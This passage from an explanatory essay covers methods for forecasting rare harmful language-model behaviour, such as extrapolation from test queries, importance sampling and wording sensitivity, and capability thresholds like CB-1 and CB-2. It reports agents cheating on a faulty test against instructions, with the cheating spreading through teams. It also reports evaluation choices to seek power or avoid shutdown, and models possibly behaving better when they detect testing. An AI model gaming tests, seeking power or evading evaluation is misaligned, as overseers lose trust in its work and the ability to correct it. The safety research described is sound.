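Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts for dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, including some with only 100 test queries, the figure was 72 percent. The average error across this wider range was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. In a safety test, a forecast that is too low is worse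 than one that is too high. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

For most of these forecasts, the team used the model's probability of producing one particular harmful sentence as a stand-in for harmful answers, because sampling thousands of answers to every query would have taken too much computation. This measure misses every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that signalled harmful content. There, the forecasts for the worst query were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5.

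The method also works on behaviour that nobody is trying to provoke. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* includes a test with 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude ordinary jobs in sales, medicine and other fields. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. In the cases that matter most, where the bad option was not the more likely one for any prompt in the test, the gap was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18 respectively.

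A deployment can also be risky without any especially bad query. If each query gets one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With 90,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of only 0.01 percent, this comes to 99.99 percent.

All of this assumes that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and study only a change in the number of queries. But users who get a refusal try another approach, and people put models to uses that did not exist when the developer wrote the tests. If no test query is in Morse code, the ten highest scores contain no information about how the model responds to Morse code, however well the line fits. The model can also break the assumption by recognising that it is in a test and behaving better than usual. Anthropic's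 *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that this may be more common than the company believes.

The largest deployments in the study were about a thousand times the size of the test. Nobody has checked a millionfold extrapolation, such as from 1,000 queries to a billion. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language summary, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The lake example shows how extrapolation could fail, because many lakes in summer have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and the drop is hard to predict from readings above that layer.

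### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

The forecast requires each query's elicitation probability, and measuring small probabilities takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per query. They put 313 openly harmful queries to five safety-trained models, first taking the most probable token at every step and then sampling 10,000 answers to each query.

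| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one answer each | Queries with at least one, 10,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The queries contained no tricks. With one answer per query, the middle three models looked about equally safe, but with repeated sampling Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to almost three times as many queries as Phi-4.

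Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and even a small error rate matters over 10,000 answers to each query. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to about 63 percent of the queries, even for a model that gave no harmful answers. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, so most of the increase for the Llama models is probably real.

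To avoid sampling so many answers, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the chance of a rare event. They shift the model's internal activity to produce an altered version that gives harmful answers more often. They then sample from this version and correct for the change:

estimate = average of h(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

Here x is a sampled answer, h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not, P(x) is the probability that the original model writes it, and Q(x) is the probability that the altered version does. Suppose 50 of 500 sampled answers are harmful, and the original model was a thousand times less likely than the altered version to write each of them. Each harmful answer counts as 0.001, the total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 0.0001. A tester who sampled the original model directly would expect only one harmful answer in 10,000.

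The altered version must not differ too much from the original. If it produces harmful answers that the original would almost never write, the corrections vary so much that the estimate is useless. Angell and colleagues therefore used a tenth of the queries to choose how much to alter the model. Their estimates then matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for flattery and for invented facts in answers to harmless questions. It reduced the number of samples more for flattery, which was the rarer of the two.

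Because their estimates took less compute, they could test how much the wording of a query matters. They had another model rewrite 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. When asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 had an estimated harm probability of about one in eight million. When the question was reworded to ask about the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances, the estimate was 28 percent. An elicitation probability therefore applies only to one exact wording, and a developer needs estimates for many wordings to draw conclusions about a subject.

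Angell and colleagues also used estimates from 30 percent of the rewritten queries to predict the worst cases among the other 70 percent, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the queries at random, so most of the 70 percent were probably rewordings of queries in the 30 percent. This is an easier task than predicting what users will ask about next year.

Their method needs access to the model's parameters, and they tried it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering. Pernice and Aranguri, in the online post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a less safe variant of the model, but they measure how often blends of the two versions comply and extrapolate the trend to the original. This needed up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling to tell which prompts would ever draw a harmful answer. They tested it on a single model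 with 4 billion parameters, and they have no theory to explain the straight-line trend they rely on. They also point out that the law found by Jones and colleagues may describe differences between prompts rather than variation in one model's answers to the same prompt. The approaches complement each other because one estimates the probability for each query and the other extrapolates from those estimates to untried queries.

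A tester who can't see inside a model can also reach the rare event in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts at random, keep the worst tenth, for example, generate variations that are at least as bad, keep the worst tenth of those, and so on. If the event occurs in 30 percent of the prompts generated after two such cuts, its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3 percent. They used this method to estimate how often prompts make a model ramble or repeat itself, with as few as 200 evaluations. The results depended heavily on how they generated the prompts. They stress that such a probability applies to a model together with a set of prompts, and does not estimate how often the behaviour will occur in deployment.

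They also describe a more direct approach by OpenAI, which estimates how often a model misbehaves in conversations that resemble real use. If the behaviour is too rare to appear in those conversations, though, the 3/n bound again limits what the test can show.

### When the situation sets the rate

The same model can break a rule rarely in one setting and nearly always in another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test contained a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Vaid instructed them not to write code that got around the test. An honest agent could still submit correct code or report the fault. Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated.

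Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's earlier code, marked as accepted if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Nobody had retrained the model, so a developer who tested agents only individually would have been wrong about the cheating rate in teams by a factor of more than ten.

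Both seeing the cheat and a sentence in the team instructions led agents to cheat. The sentence stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given this sentence and an empty record, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents given an empty record without the sentence. In a later experiment that included the sentence, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent. Because the sentence and the example each had a large effect, a tester would have had to think of both to cover the risk.

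An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the faulty test. Warnings from an honest teammate worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82 percent when it was already marked as accepted.

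In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. This is a more serious problem for sampling than a single unusual situation, because the formulas above treat failures as independent, and here one failure made the next more likely by creating the situation in which agents cheat. A risky situation can therefore account for a growing share of use after release, even if its share was negligible at the start.

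Cheating did not always spread. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. When agents moved to a new problem within the same conversation, seeing an accepted cheat beforehand raised their cheating rate from 32 to 70 percent, but the rate was 39 percent when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

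Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. By the 3/n rule, its cheating rate could still be up to about 3.5 percent, and perhaps higher because the 84 cases came from only 14 problems. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model. The ranking of models may therefore depend on the setting.

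None of this fits the argument about rare skills. The agents already knew how to cheat, and most of them did not cheat when they were alone. A tester needed to put them in the right situation, which running more ordinary tests would not have done.

### What a test of one model can't show about the next

The forecasting methods apply to a single finished model. The slope and intercept that Jones and colleagues fit describe how that model responds to a range of queries, and extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000 is possible because both sets go to the same model. If the model can't work out how to make a substance, useful instructions have an elicitation probability of practically zero on every query, and there is no tail to extrapolate. The next model may have acquired the missing skill, in which case the old line doesn't apply to it.

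Companies nevertheless have to judge each new model against fixed risk thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains the two that the company uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

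In November it released Mythos 5.2 and judged that this model had not crossed CB-2 either. (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are one underlying model, and that Fable has stronger safeguards for general use.) Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which teams used the model on hard research problems, one of them about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. According to the passages that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes from the system card:

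- No report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.
- Of the 16 participants on the bacteriophage problem, 13 thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model.
- The model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

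Mowshowitz agrees with the decision. The results improved modestly, and he thinks there is only a small chance that the improvement pushed the model over the threshold. But he expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' usual failures, causing a sudden, large improvement, and he doubts that this method would detect it in advance. He also asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

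His doubt seems justified. The exercise measures what people can do with today's model, so it would presumably detect a large jump only after a model had made one. That is useful if testing comes before release, as it did here, but it gives no warning before the company has trained the model. Although the time saved nearly doubled, feasibility stayed low. If feasibility depends on a single missing ability, such as judging which details matter, it could stay low for several generations of models and then rise quickly.

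Progress in other areas isn't enough to tell when that might happen. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, called Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose results can be checked. The same model improved only modestly in biology. An overall measure of capability would hide this difference, much as average loss hides differences between individual skills.

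Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in its August assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured increases in capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* also lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

### Which early signs would help

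A developer can get some warning of a dangerous ability by measuring things that change before it appears. The simplest measure is a continuous score, such as the share of a procedure's steps that a model gets right, which can rise steadily while complete successes are still too rare to notice. For knowledge, the score can be the probability that the model gives to the right answer, although Magnusson and colleagues found that this worked for programming but hardly at all for mathematics.

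A continuous score helps less when chance in training affects whether a model learns the skill, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The share of runs that produce the skill is then more informative than the score of any one run. A company won't train its largest model ten times, but it could train ten similar small models at each of several sizes. If the skill appears in none of the ten at one size, two at the next and five at the one after, a single larger model will quite possibly have it too. Ten failures are weak reassurance, however, because they are compatible with a success rate of up to 26 percent.

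Testing component skills can also give warning of a dangerous capability. In experiments by Liu, Sun and colleagues, models usually learned composite tasks no earlier than their parts, so a developer can list the skills a dangerous task requires and test each one separately. The system card for Mythos 5.2 suggests that the model is already strong at searching the literature and analysing data, but weak at judging novelty and relevance. A sharp improvement in that judgement would therefore be more alarming than more time saved on reading papers. However, the order doesn't always hold, and the approach doesn't work for a single obscure fact, which has no parts to test.

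Developers can also try to bring the ability out early, as practice with multiple-choice questions brought out knowledge that models already had. If a short round of fine-tuning on safe stand-ins for a dangerous task makes today's model good at them, the next model may be good at them without fine-tuning. A failed attempt is weaker evidence about the next model, because a better method might have succeeded.

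Each of these signs needs a threshold that the developer sets before seeing the results. Anthropic could, for example, announce that it will treat CB-2 as crossed if two separate teams score 5 out of 10 for feasibility, or if the model picks out the important technical details as often as a specialist does. The exact values would be debatable, but outsiders could tell how close each new model had come to reaching them.
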